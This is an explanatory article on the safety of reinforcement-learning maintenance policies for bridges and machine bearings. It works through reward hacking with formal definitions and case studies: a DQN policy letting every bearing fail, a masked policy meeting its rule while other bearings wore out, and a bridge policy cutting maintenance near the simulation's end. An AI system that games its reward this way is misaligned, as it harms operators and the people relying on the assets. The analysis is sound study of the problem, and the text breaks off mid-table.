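# Is a maintenance policy trained by reward in simulation safe to follow on real assets?

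## Maintenance as a decision problem, and what a safe policy must do

Bridges, pipes, rails and machines wear out, so their owners must repeatedly decide which to inspect, repair or replace and which to leave alone for another year. Most owners decide by simple rules. Koutas, Bismut and Straub (2023), in *An investigation of belief-free DRL and MCTS for inspection and maintenance planning*, describe present practice in civil infrastructure as fixed inspection intervals and similar legacy rules, combined with expert judgement. Such rules are easy to follow and audit, but they ignore relevant information. For example, "repair every bridge whose condition rating drops to 4" takes no account of the remaining budget, or of the bridge next door that has just dropped to 3.

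Reinforcement learning is another way to arrive at a maintenance rule. A program controls simulated assets, receives a number called the reward after each decision, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. The resulting rule, called a policy, maps the observed condition of the assets to a maintenance action. In this field it is usually a neural network. Someone at the owner or the regulator has to approve the policy before it is used on a real bridge. That person needs to know what problem the program was solving and what "safe" should mean for the resulting policy.

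### Three bridges and one budget

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy on a model small enough to describe almost completely. In the model, three dissimilar bridges cross one river and share a maintenance budget. Each has a condition rating from 0 to 9 on the scale of the National Bridge Inventory, the US federal register of bridges. A rating of 7 or more counts as good, 5 or 6 as fair and 4 or less as poor; at 0 the bridge has failed. The bridges start nearly new, with ratings drawn at random from 7, 8 and 9.

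Each year the policy picks one of four actions for each bridge: do nothing (cost 0), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) or replacement (4). The budget is 10 units for every four years, and unspent money lapses. This is tight, since minor maintenance on every bridge every year would cost 12 units over the same period. There are 64 combinations of actions for the three bridges, and a full budget covers all of them except replacing all three at once. When the policy chooses a combination that exceeds the remaining budget, the simulator uses the first affordable combination in its list instead, which is to do nothing on any bridge. The simulation stops at the 20-year planning horizon, or earlier if any bridge reaches 0.

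Engineers call a model of this form a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. A bridge rated 6 therefore has the same prospects whether it dropped to 6 last year or ten years ago. Anything from the past that matters has to be part of the state, so Gross's state includes the money left, the year and the three ratings. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (Andriotis and Papakonstantinou, 2020) treats budget limits the same way, adding the running total to the state so that the policy can ration what remains.

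The transition probabilities describe decay and repair. Without maintenance, a bridge in Gross's model either keeps its rating for the year or drops by one level, and a drop becomes more likely as the condition worsens. Gross made up most of these probabilities, taking only those for ratings 4 to 7 from earlier work on a bridge's stay cables, and warns readers to treat the absolute results with caution. Relying on borrowed or assumed values is common in the field. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses a coarser model with four condition states and yearly steps. Its decay probabilities come from older literature, and its repair effects are assumptions.

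### The reward and what the policy maximizes

After each year the simulator in Gross's model returns

$$
rew(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{c(a)}{12} & \text{if the next state is not terminal,}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if it is,}\end{cases}
$$

where $c(a)$ is the total cost of the year's actions and 12 is the price of replacing all three bridges. A year without spending earns 1. A year with one minor and one major repair costs 3 and earns 0.75. Gross gives the range of the reward as 0.5 to 1, but the formula does not bear this out: a policy may spend its whole budget of 10 in one year, and then it earns 1 − 10/12, or 1/6. An approver who relied on the stated range would underestimate how strongly the reward discourages heavy spending.

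Failure has no separate penalty, but the policy loses the rewards from the years that would have followed. "Terminal" covers both a failed bridge and the end of year 20, so the reward for the final step is 0 whether or not a bridge has failed.

Training does not aim at the reward of any single year. It aims at the expected return, the average over all the ways chance could play out of

$$
\sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t \, rew(s_t, a_t),
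$$

where $N$ is the length of the simulation and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further time step shrinks a future reward. Gross used 0.99. Nineteen yearly payments of 1 then come to about 17.4, and a replacement in the first year takes a third of a point off that total.

The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of the time step. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon, the period over which future rewards still count substantially, at $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For a discount factor of 0.99, that is 100 steps. In Gross's model, where each step is a year, the horizon would be a century, and a reward 20 years away would still count for 82% of its value. Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026), in *Planning or Learning*, used the same discount factor to train policies for six machine bearings, but with ten-second steps. Their effective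 horizon is therefore about 17 minutes, while even the shortest-lived bearing runs for 86 minutes before it fails.

### How a program learns from simulated years

The best policy for a small enough MDP can be computed exactly. Gross's model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, which is still manageable. Ten bridges with four actions each would have more than a million combinations of actions every year, and the number of states grows the same way. Reinforcement learning avoids enumerating every state and action by learning from simulated runs, or episodes.

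Two algorithms recur in this literature. Deep Q-learning (DQN) trains a network to estimate, for every action available in a state, the discounted sum of rewards that will follow. After each simulated step, the program compares its old estimate with the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times its best estimate for the next state, and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference. It often acts at random early in training, but less and less as training goes on. *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* (2025), whose planner belongs to this family, stores the simulated years in a buffer and learns from small batches sampled from it, because consecutive years are too similar to train on well in their original order. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Gross used, trains the policy directly. The network gives each action a probability, and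 the program runs a batch of episodes, estimates which actions turned out better than expected in their state, and makes those more likely. PPO also removes the incentive to move any probability beyond a set margin in one round of updates, which Lee and colleagues set at 20%.

In both algorithms a failed bridge matters only through the rewards. Neither contains a separate notion of danger.

Gross's PPO policy trained for 10,000 episodes, up to 200,000 simulated years. No operator has that much history, and none would let a program randomly neglect a bridge in use. Koutas and colleagues trace the appeal of these methods to computer games, where mistakes have no real-life consequences and unlimited data can be generated much faster than real time. A maintenance simulator has the same advantages, but they point out that failures are rare, so the program seldom encounters the event it most needs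 to learn about. If a bridge fails in one episode out of a thousand, 10,000 episodes contain about ten failures.

### What an unsafe maintenance decision looks like

The most familiar unsafe decision is to put off a repair for too long. In January 2022, the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into a park with a bus and four cars on it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) traces the inspection history back to 2005. From 2007 on, every inspection report recommended repairs to the rusted-through stiffeners of the legs, except the 2014 report, which recommended no maintenance at all. The city never made the repairs. The superstructure, which carries the deck, was rated 5 until 2009 and 4 from 2011 to 2021. About 7% of US bridges are rated 4 or worse, and that rating alone does not mean a bridge is unsafe, so waiting looked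 ordinary in any single year. A policy that weighs the certain cost of a repair now against a small chance of loss later may likewise favor waiting every year.

When assets share a budget or a crew, a policy can also neglect one asset for another. Lee and colleagues gave their six bearings a single crew that can service only one at a time. In Gross's network, replacing two bridges and giving the third major maintenance uses up the whole budget, so doing this at the start of a cycle leaves no money until the next one. Each of those actions might look reasonable to an engineer responsible for that bridge alone, so the approver has to judge them together.

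Needless intervention is a less obvious safety problem. Gross gives the replacement of fully functional bridges as an example of unsafe behaviour. The budget is limited, so 4 units spent on a sound bridge are unavailable when another one decays. An intervention can also introduce faults. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection* quotes aviation figures from the industry association IATA and the US regulator, suggesting that incorrect maintenance started one in three chains of events leading to an accident and that maintenance errors contributed to 27.4% of fatalities. *Maintenance and inspection as risk factors in helicopter accidents* examines the same link for helicopters. These percentages do not apply to bridges, but bridge repairs can also introduce faults, and a policy trained in a simulator where every repair succeeds cannot learn to account for that risk.

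### Writing the safety requirement apart from the reward

A reward combines savings and failures into one total, so enough savings can offset a failure. A safety requirement is a separate limit, set by the operator, that no saving can offset. Keeping it separate also gives the approver an independent way to judge the policy, since a high return shows only that the policy is good at earning the reward.

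Andriotis and Papakonstantinou distinguish hard constraints, which must hold in every possible run, from soft ones, which hold on average or with a stated probability. A budget is usually hard, because the cost of each action is known. A limit on failure is usually soft, because decay is random. Lee and colleagues did impose a hard ban on failures in a conventional planning program, by giving any failure an infinite cost, and no bearings failed. But their program had accurate figures for each bearing's remaining life, and few bridge owners have such figures for their bridges.

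Soft limits come in several forms, and they do not protect the same thing.

*A limit on expected cost.* Andriotis and Papakonstantinou define risk as the expected discounted sum of damage costs over the life of the system, and require it to stay below a given amount. This suits an owner or insurer who measures risk in money. Under this limit, a 5% chance of losing $10 million is equivalent to a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million, since both average $500,000. Discounting weakens the limit further, because at a factor of 0.95 a year, a collapse in year 20 counts only 36% as much as a collapse today.

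*A limit on the probability of failure over a horizon.* Setting the cost of entering the failed state to 1, all other damage costs to 0 and the discount factor to 1 in the same formula makes the expected sum equal to the probability of failure by the end of the horizon, provided that a failed system stays failed. With no discounting, late failures count as much as early ones. The choice of threshold matters. Gross's trained policy, with a computed failure probability of 3.55% over 20 years, would meet a limit of 5% but not one of 1%. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou also describe a related limit on the probability that total cost exceeds a given sum.

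A safe policy must limit the probability of failure for each asset as well as for the whole network. In Gross's model, "failed" means that any of the three bridges has reached 0. If each bridge independently has a 1% chance of failing, the network's chance of failing is 2.97%. It is also 2.97% if two bridges never fail and the third carries all the risk, which the people who drive over the third bridge may find unacceptable. A limit per bridge rules this out, but it cannot replace the network limit, because an owner of 1,000 pipes who allows each a 1% chance of failure should expect ten failures.

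The requirement must also define failure. On the inventory scale, a bridge rated 1 is closed to traffic, and one rated 2 may have to close unless someone monitors it closely. If the requirement mentions only rating 0, a policy can meet it while bridges stay closed for years. For the three-bridge network, a usable requirement might be: starting from the present ratings, with a budget of 10 every four years, the probability that any bridge falls to 2 or lower within 20 years is at most 1%, and the probability for each individual bridge is at most 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative. The operator has to choose the actual ones, and should do so before seeing what the policy achieves.

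Design codes and risk registers often state failure probabilities per year, so the approver will need to convert. If an asset that has survived so far fails in any given year with probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure in 20 years is

$$
P_{20} = 1 - (1-p)^{20}.
$$

For $p$ = 0.1% this gives 1.98%, and for $p$ = 1% it gives 18.2%. Conversely, a limit of 1% over 20 years allows about 0.05% a year, or 1 in 2,000.

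The formula assumes the same risk every year, which is rarely true of assets that decay. An asset with no risk for ten years and then 0.2% a year for ten more also has a 20-year risk of 1.98%, but its yearly risk in the second decade is twice the constant rate that gives the same total. In Gross's model, which is an extreme case, a bridge that starts at 7 and loses at most one level a year cannot fail before the seventh year. An owner who cares about the worst year should therefore set a yearly limit as well as a 20-year one.

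### Three ways to go wrong

A policy can break such a requirement because the reward is wrong, because the program learned poorly, or because the simulator differs from the real assets. A wrong reward needs rewriting, since more training only makes the policy better at the wrong task. More training or a different algorithm may fix poor learning. Correcting the simulator requires data from the real assets.

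Lee and colleagues' bearing results show the first two problems. With a penalty of 100 for each failure, their DQN policy let all six bearings fail at a total cost of 8,134, while the planner avoided every failure at a cost of 49,176. The DQN policy was much better by the cost formula, so if the operator wanted no failures, the reward was wrong. With a penalty of 10,000, the DQN policy still lost 5.7 bearings on average and cost 66,856, while the planner's cost stayed at 49,176. The safe schedule was now cheaper, but the program failed to find it.

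The boundary is less clear than it appears from those figures. Lee and colleagues suspect that the discount factor gave distant failures almost no weight during training, which would make the objective partly responsible after all. They call this explanation plausible but not proven, and list others, including the exploration schedule and errors in the network's estimates.

It makes sense to examine the reward first, because this takes little more than the formula and some arithmetic, and a fault there makes it pointless to study the trained network in detail. The next step is to check the policy's behaviour inside the model, where the transition probabilities are known and a computer can calculate what the policy will do. Comparing the model with the real assets is the hardest step to finish, and it needs inspection records and operating experience. In Gross's model, a bridge rated 4 has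 at least four years before it can fail. The Fern Hollow Bridge was rated 4 in September 2021 and collapsed four months later. The rating may have been too generous. According to the NTSB's *Maintenance and Oversight Failures Led to 2022 Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse* (2024), the inspections did not comply with guidance, and a correct calculation of the bridge's load capacity would have required its closure. A policy trained to rely on the ratings would have gone wrong whether or not this one was accurate.

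## How a reward can make the unsafe action the best one

The reward is the training program's only information about what the operator wants, and it is nearly always an approximation. An operator wants bridges that stay up at an acceptable cost, while the simulator returns a number calculated from prices and penalties. Researchers call that number the proxy reward. The true reward would rank outcomes exactly as the operator does. Nobody can write it down in full, but people can usually say which of two outcomes they prefer, and a proxy reward is faulty if it scores the less preferred outcome higher.

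### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$
J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').
$$

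Replacing $\pi$ with $\pi'$ then raises the score and makes the outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it never scores a worse outcome above a better one. In this example, omitting rooms is harmless as long as the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single included room. Maintenance rewards often omit more important things, such as lost production or the condition of the assets when the simulation ends.

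Skalse and colleagues also proved that hackability is almost unavoidable. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, each weighted by the discounted number of times the policy visits that state and takes that action. If policies may choose actions at random, a small change of policy can shift these weights in many directions, and at least one direction raises the return under one reward while lowering it under the other. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. For a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable pairs of rewards always exist. That helps an approver who compares four or five candidate policies, but training searches a far larger set.

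An approver therefore learns little from the fact that a maintenance reward is hackable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make the same objection: hackability does not tell anyone whether the policy that comes out of training does good or harm. A more practical definition, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed in 2024, compares the trained policy with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates it, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has

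$$
J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}),
$$

given a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy meets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, notes that it is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and proves that the proxies its own repair method produces are not hackable in this sense. In maintenance the natural reference is the incumbent policy, the rule now in use. The question for the approver becomes whether maximizing this reward could leave the assets worse off than they are today.

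The correlation condition can be impossible to check in this field. If the incumbent policy has never let a bridge fail, its records contain no variation in failures, so nobody can calculate how well the reward tracks them. Even a high correlation would not guarantee that the reward is safe to optimize. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated tasks. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable, even though the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of them. In four cases the drop was sudden. For example, a car controlled by a small network learned to merge onto a highway, but with a larger network it learned to stop on the ramp, which raised the average speed of the other cars and left its own passengers stuck there.

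Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three types, all of which can occur in maintenance. A misweighted reward includes the right items but gives them the wrong weights. A reward with an ontological error measures the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of travel time. A reward with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a period.

Marklund and colleagues raise a further problem with a single reference policy, which is that it gives no sense of scale. A policy slightly worse than the incumbent and a ruinous one both count as hacking. They propose two anchors. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what the operator gets if nobody deploys the new policy, and the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is that of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, between 0 and 1, if

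$$
V \le V^{\emptyset} - \eta\,(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}).
$$

The orthogonal value is hard to calculate for a real network, but the result of never maintaining anything could serve as a rough substitute. Suppose the failure probability over 20 years is 1% under the present rule, 41% with no maintenance and 3% under the new policy. The present rule lowers the probability by 40 percentage points, and the new policy loses 2 of those points, or 5% of the benefit. An owner can then see how far the new policy falls short of the present rule, and may still refuse it.

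### Six bearings and one crew

The bearing study by Lee and colleagues is small enough to test these ideas with a calculator. They used vibration recordings of six bearings run until they failed, after 515, 797, 871, 911, 1,637 and 2,803 steps of ten seconds each. In the simulation, all six run side by side for 8,000 steps, or about 22 hours. At each step the crew can do nothing or service one bearing, which restores it to new unless it has already failed.

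The cost of an episode is the sum of 1 per step for each running bearing, 25 for each service, and a penalty for each failure. Lee and colleagues set the penalty at 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000. A bearing adds no running cost while the crew services it, and no further cost of any kind after it fails. The reward is the negative of the cost.

The planner searches 20 steps ahead for the lowest-cost schedule without failures, takes the first step and searches again. Lee and colleagues compared it with DQN, trained for 1,500 episodes, and PPO, trained for 1,000, using three random seeds for each. The table below shows average costs, with the average number of failures in parentheses, for the version in which a serviced bearing repeats its recorded life. The column for never maintaining follows from the cost formula and the six lifetimes and does not appear in the paper.

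| Failure penalty | Never maintaining | Planner | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,134 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 8,134 (6.0) | 15,918 (5.2) |
| 500 | 10,534 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 10,534 (6.0) | 32,973 (3.4) |
| 1,000 | 13,534 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 13,534 (6.0) | 25,330 (5.1) |
| 5,000 | 37,534 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 37,534 (6.0) | 47,427 (2.6) |
| 10,000 | 67,534 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 66,856 (5.7) | 54,780 (1.2) |

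Lee and colleagues also ran a version in which each serviced bearing gets a new lifetime drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the six recorded ones. The planner again avoided every failure, at a cost of 48,936, and DQN's results were identical up to a penalty of 5,000. PPO did worse at the highest penalty, with 3.8 failures and a cost of 66,738.

### Why never maintaining was cheapest

The six lifetimes add up to 7,534 steps, so a policy that never services anything incurs 7,534 in running costs plus six penalties. DQN's cost equals this sum exactly at every penalty up to 5,000. Lee and colleagues report that DQN converged to almost no maintenance, and by this arithmetic that was also the lowest-cost policy available to it.

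Keeping all six bearings running for 8,000 steps costs 48,000. Each service costs 25 but saves 1 in running cost, so the planner's 49 services add a net 24 each and bring its total to 49,176. That is 41,642 more than never maintaining costs before penalties. Without maintenance all six bearings fail, so the two policies cost the same when the penalty per failure is 41,642 / 6, or about 6,940. If the penalty is lower, the operator saves money by letting all six fail.

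The break-even penalty also varies by bearing. The shortest-lived bearing needs 15 services to last 8,000 steps, and keeping it running earns more reward than letting it fail only if the failure penalty exceeds 7,845. The longest-lived bearing needs two services, and its break-even penalty is 5,245. At any penalty below 5,245, servicing any bearing lowers the total reward, so a perfect optimizer would make the same choice as DQN. If the operator wants no failures, that choice is reward hacking under either definition, with the planner's schedule as the reference.

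An early failure earns more reward than a late one because it spares the operator more running costs. A bearing that fails at step 515 avoids 7,485 steps of them, which add up to more than the 5,000 penalty for failure, even though that penalty is 200 times the price of a service. The formula leaves out the benefit of a running machine, which is presumably why someone buys one. In the terms of Pan and colleagues, this is closer to an ontological error than to misweighting, because the formula counts running costs in place of the value of keeping the plant in operation.

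Adding a small charge for downtime would change the result. If the reward also deducted 1 for each step a bearing stayed failed, as a minimal charge for lost production, never maintaining would lose 48,000 plus six failure penalties. The average break-even penalty would fall from 6,940 to 196, and at a penalty of 500 every bearing would be worth servicing. An approver who sees only that the failure penalty seems too low would ask for a higher one. Adding the downtime charge instead corrects the omission that caused the problem, and the operator can usually estimate that charge from its own accounts.

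PPO's results look better from the operator's side because PPO was worse at optimizing a bad reward, which made it safer. At every penalty up to 5,000, it cost more than never maintaining but lost fewer bearings. This fits the pattern Pan and colleagues found, in which more capable policies earned more proxy reward and less true reward. A team that replaced PPO with a stronger algorithm and kept the same cost formula could expect more failures. With three seeds and no significance tests, the bearing data alone would not establish such a trend, but the arithmetic here also supports it.

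The study's simple baseline is a rule that services any bearing with less than 25% of its life left. Lee and colleagues report a cost of 231,336 for it, which by the same arithmetic implies 7,639 services in 8,000 steps. Servicing each bearing once, when it crosses the threshold, would take about 65 services, for a total cost of roughly 49,600. Either the rule they ran differs from the one they describe, or it keeps servicing bearings it has already restored. Its reported cost is therefore poor evidence against simple rules, which might come within 1% of the planner's cost.

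### Does discounting hide late failures?

Lee and colleagues suspect that DQN neglected the bearings because most failures lie far beyond its effective horizon of about 100 steps. For an exact optimizer this explanation does not hold, because a service can wait. Five hundred steps before a failure, the penalty does count for almost nothing, but there is no reason to act then. The decision that matters comes one step before the failure, when discounting has hardly reduced the penalty at all. Servicing the bearing at that point costs 25 now, plus 1 for every step it goes on running:

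$$
25 + (0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + \dots) = 25 + 99 = 124.
$$

The next service, at least 515 steps later, adds about 0.1. An exact optimizer would therefore service every bearing just in time once the penalty exceeded about 125. At penalties of 500, 1,000 and 5,000, DQN failed to find the best policy for the discounted objective it trained on.

Discounting also moves the break-even penalty in the opposite direction from what the explanation suggests. At a factor of 0.999, the future running costs of a serviced bearing weigh ten times as much, and the break-even penalty rises to about 1,050. Without discounting, it is about 6,940. Under this formula, a longer horizon makes letting the bearing fail more attractive because it counts more of the running costs that failure avoids. When Lee and colleagues repeated the DQN training at 0.999, the DQN's behaviour hardly changed.

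Function approximation may be part of the reason DQN never learned to service a bearing in time. The network receives each bearing's remaining life as a fraction. For the longest-lived bearing, the last hundred steps take up less than 4% of that scale, so the network has to learn a steep change over a narrow range.

Exploration may matter more. DQN starts by acting at random, and six of its seven actions are services. If it picks among them evenly, each bearing gets a service every seven steps on average and never gets old. Later in training only 5% of actions are random, but even if DQN otherwise does nothing, each bearing still gets a random service about every 140 steps. At that rate, the chance of going without a service is about 2.5% over the shortest-lived bearing's 515 steps and about 2 in a billion over the longest-lived bearing's 2,803 steps. DQN would have been penalized for thousands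 of needless services and seen very few failures. The training logs would show whether this happened.

### A tenfold penalty and a blocked action

Lee and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to multiply the failure penalty by ten during training but keep the original for evaluation. This made almost no difference to DQN. With a penalty of 5,000 in evaluation and 50,000 in training, all six bearings still failed in every run, at a cost of exactly 37,534.

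The way they chose the final policy may explain part of this. They saved a copy of the network every 200 episodes, ran each copy for five episodes, and kept the one with the lowest average cost. That cost was undiscounted and used the original penalty. At a penalty of 5,000, a copy that had learned to prevent every failure would have had a cost of at least 49,000, which is higher than that of a copy that did nothing. The selection step could therefore have discarded the policies that the higher penalty was supposed to produce. The paper does not report the discarded copies, so this is only a possibility. An approver should ask for those copies and for the measure the developers used to choose among them, because that measure helps determine the final policy, as the reward does.

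At an evaluation penalty of 10,000, the planner's schedule becomes cheaper than never maintaining by more than 18,000, so the selection step would have favoured a careful policy. Yet ordinary DQN lost 5.7 bearings on average, and DQN with the tenfold penalty lost 4.7, at a cost of 65,744. The reward was adequate, but DQN failed to learn from it.

Their other remedy was an action mask. Whenever a working bearing had less than 25% of its life left, the program had to service a bearing, though not necessarily that one. PPO lost fewer bearings with the mask, and in one setting, a penalty of 5,000, it lost none and cost 58,846. But at a penalty of 10,000 it lost 1.1 on average, and with random new lifetimes it lost between 1.2 and 2.7. DQN with the mask still lost five of six at a penalty of 100, for a cost of 33,703.

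That last figure is precise enough to show what the policy was probably doing. Subtracting five penalties leaves 33,203. If the longest-lived bearing survives and the other five run to failure untouched, running costs come to 12,731. The remaining 20,472 equals exactly 853 services at a net 24 each. In this scenario, the bearings' lifetimes also imply that the mask applies on 853 steps, with 850 before the fifth failure and three after it, when only the survivor is left. No other choice of survivor gives a whole number of services.

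So the policy seems to have met the rule by repeatedly servicing the longest-lived bearing while the bearings that had triggered the mask wore out. When only one working bearing remained, the mask forced the crew to service it, so this mask permits at most five failures. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, notes that a policy can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward, and this looks like an example. When lifetimes are known, a mask that required service for the bearing in danger would have prevented all six failures, because even the shortest-lived bearing gives 128 steps of warning and each service takes one step. Constrained training and shields build on this idea, and their rules must be worded with the same care.

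### What a late failure costs in the bridge reward

The three-bridge reward in the study by Gross has a different fault. After a failure, the policy loses only the rewards still to come, so the penalty shrinks as the simulation nears its end.

Minor maintenance on one bridge costs 1 unit and lowers the year's reward by 1/12, or 0.083. Suppose it also lowers the probability that a bridge fails this year from $p$ to $p'$. A failure forfeits this year's reward and every later one. If $F$ is the discounted value of the later rewards, the repair pays for itself when

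$$
(1-p')\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{12} + F\right) > (1-p)(1 + F).
$$

If the repair removes nearly all of the risk, so that $p'$ is close to 0, this simplifies to

$$
p - p' > \frac{1/12}{1+F}.
$$

A failure in year 1 would lose 19 years of rewards, worth 17.4 after discounting if the policy spends nothing more. To be worthwhile, the repair must then reduce the risk of failure by about 0.5 percentage points. In year 19, the last year that can earn a reward, only that year's reward is at stake, so the repair must reduce the risk by 8.3 points. The table gives the same calculation for other years and costlier repairs. Gross's paper does not include this calculation.

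| Year | Discounted reward at stake | Minor maintenance | Major maintenance | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 0.5 points | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 18 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| 19 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 0 | every action earns 0 | every action earns 0 | every action earns 0 |

Expected later spending lowers $F$, which raises the thresholds slightly. A policy that spends its full budget, 2.5 units a year on average, would have about 13.8 at stake in year 1 and need a reduction of 0.6 points.

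An engineer may find the same result easier to judge when it is expressed in bridge replacements. One point of reward is worth 12 units of cost, and replacing a bridge costs 4. The reward therefore penalizes a failure in year 1 as much as 52 replacements, a failure in year 19 as much as three, and a failure in year 20 not at all. Few owners would say that a collapse matters one-seventeenth as much because it happens 18 years later. Nearly all of the difference arises because the simulation ends after year 20, and discounting at 0.99 accounts for only a small part.

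Because a neglected bridge loses at most one rating level a year, the effect starts well before year 20. A bridge rated 4 at the start of year 17 takes at least four years to reach 0, so it cannot fail before the end of year 20, when the rewards stop. The best policy for this reward therefore spends nothing on such a bridge from then on, although engineers class it as poor. A safety requirement that covers 20 years would count a collapse in year 20, but the reward does not. Gross found that the trained policy cuts back on maintenance when it estimates that the end is near, and calls this a form of reward hacking.

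This is an error of scope in Pan and colleagues' classification. Simulating 40 years for a policy that will serve for 20 would largely remove it, since a failure in year 20 would then lose the policy 18.2 points, slightly more than a failure in year 1 does now. However, training would take longer and rely on more years of assumed decay. Alternatively, the simulator could add a final reward based on the state in which the policy leaves the bridges, for instance by deducting the cost of restoring each one to a rating of 7, plus a large penalty for any that has failed. The operator would have to defend the size of these deductions, but leaving them out is equivalent to setting them to zero.

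### Auditing the reward before training

Someone with the reward formula, the prices and rough lifetimes can find faults like these with a spreadsheet before training. They can calculate the return of a few simple policies and check whether the reward ranks them as the operator would.

The do-nothing policy comes first, and for the bearings it costs 7,534 plus six penalties. The auditor can work out the cost of proper maintenance without a planner. Dividing 8,000 steps by each bearing's lifetime shows that 48 services are enough to keep every bearing from failing, for a total cost of 49,152, which is within 24 of the planner's total. By comparing the costs of these two policies, the auditor could have predicted DQN's result at four of the five penalties.

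Whether maintaining the three bridges earns more reward than neglecting them depends on how fast they decay. A policy that spends the whole budget evenly and loses no bridge earns about 13.8. Doing nothing earns the same if the bridges last about 15 years without maintenance, and more if they last longer than that on average. The auditor can read the decay probabilities from the model.

The always-repair policy tests for the opposite fault, a reward that encourages needless work. When the crew is busy at every step, the bearings cost 240,000, almost five times as much as under proper maintenance, so this reward does not have that fault. One that favored high condition ratings and penalized repairs only slightly could fail the test, and a policy trained on it might replace sound bridges.

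Next the auditor calculates what one failure would cost near the start, in the middle and in the last year, and expresses each cost as a number of repairs or replacements so that an engineer can judge whether it is reasonable. The bearing formula fails this check because an early failure saves money, and the bridge formula fails because a late failure costs almost nothing. Looking only at the penalty, or noticing that there was none, would not have revealed either problem.

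Each of these calculations needs repeating for every version of the objective in use. The bearing study had three: a discounted cost for training, the same cost with a penalty ten times as large, and an undiscounted cost for choosing the final network. At a penalty of 5,000, the best policy was to service the bearings under the first two and to let them fail under the third. Developers who report only one of these costs may not have noticed that the best policy depends on which one they use.

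The comparison should also include the incumbent policy, which is the reference that matters for the decision. If the reward ranks doing nothing above the incumbent and the operator does not, the auditor has found a pair of policies that meets the definition of Skalse and colleagues, and the reward should go back to its designers. That finding is conclusive within the model, but a pass is much weaker evidence, because training will search through policies that nobody thought to evaluate, and by the theorem the reward will rank some of them wrongly. The audit also cannot detect a failure to learn. At a penalty of 10,000, the bearing reward would have passed the do-nothing test, but the trained policy still lost nearly every bearing.

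## Computing the trained policy's failure probability in the model

Even with a sound reward, the approver has to find out what the trained network does, and inside the model this can be calculated. Once a fixed policy chooses every action in an MDP, only the random transitions remain, and they form the induced Markov chain. Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability that this chain reaches a given kind of state, such as one in which a bridge has failed.

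### A three-state asset worked by hand

Take a single asset that is good, worn or failed. Each year a good asset becomes worn with probability 0.2. Repairing a worn asset restores it with probability 0.9, leaves it worn with probability 0.08 and ends in failure with probability 0.02. A worn asset that nobody repairs fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays worn. These numbers are invented for illustration. In PRISM, a common language for such models, the asset takes a few lines:

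```
mdp
module asset
  s : [0..2] init 0;    // 0 = good, 1 = worn, 2 = failed
  [wait]   s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=0) + 0.2:(s'=1);
  [wait]   s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [repair] s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.08:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=2);
  [end]    s=2 -> 1:(s'=2);
endmodule
label "failed" = s=2;
```

Each line in square brackets names an action, the state in which it is available, and the possible next states with their probabilities. A worn asset has two such lines, so someone has to choose between waiting and repairing. A policy that always repairs removes the line for waiting on a worn asset, which leaves a Markov chain. The probabilities for an asset that starts in the good state then change as follows.

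| Year | Good | Worn | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.176 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.8144 | 0.1781 | 0.0075 |

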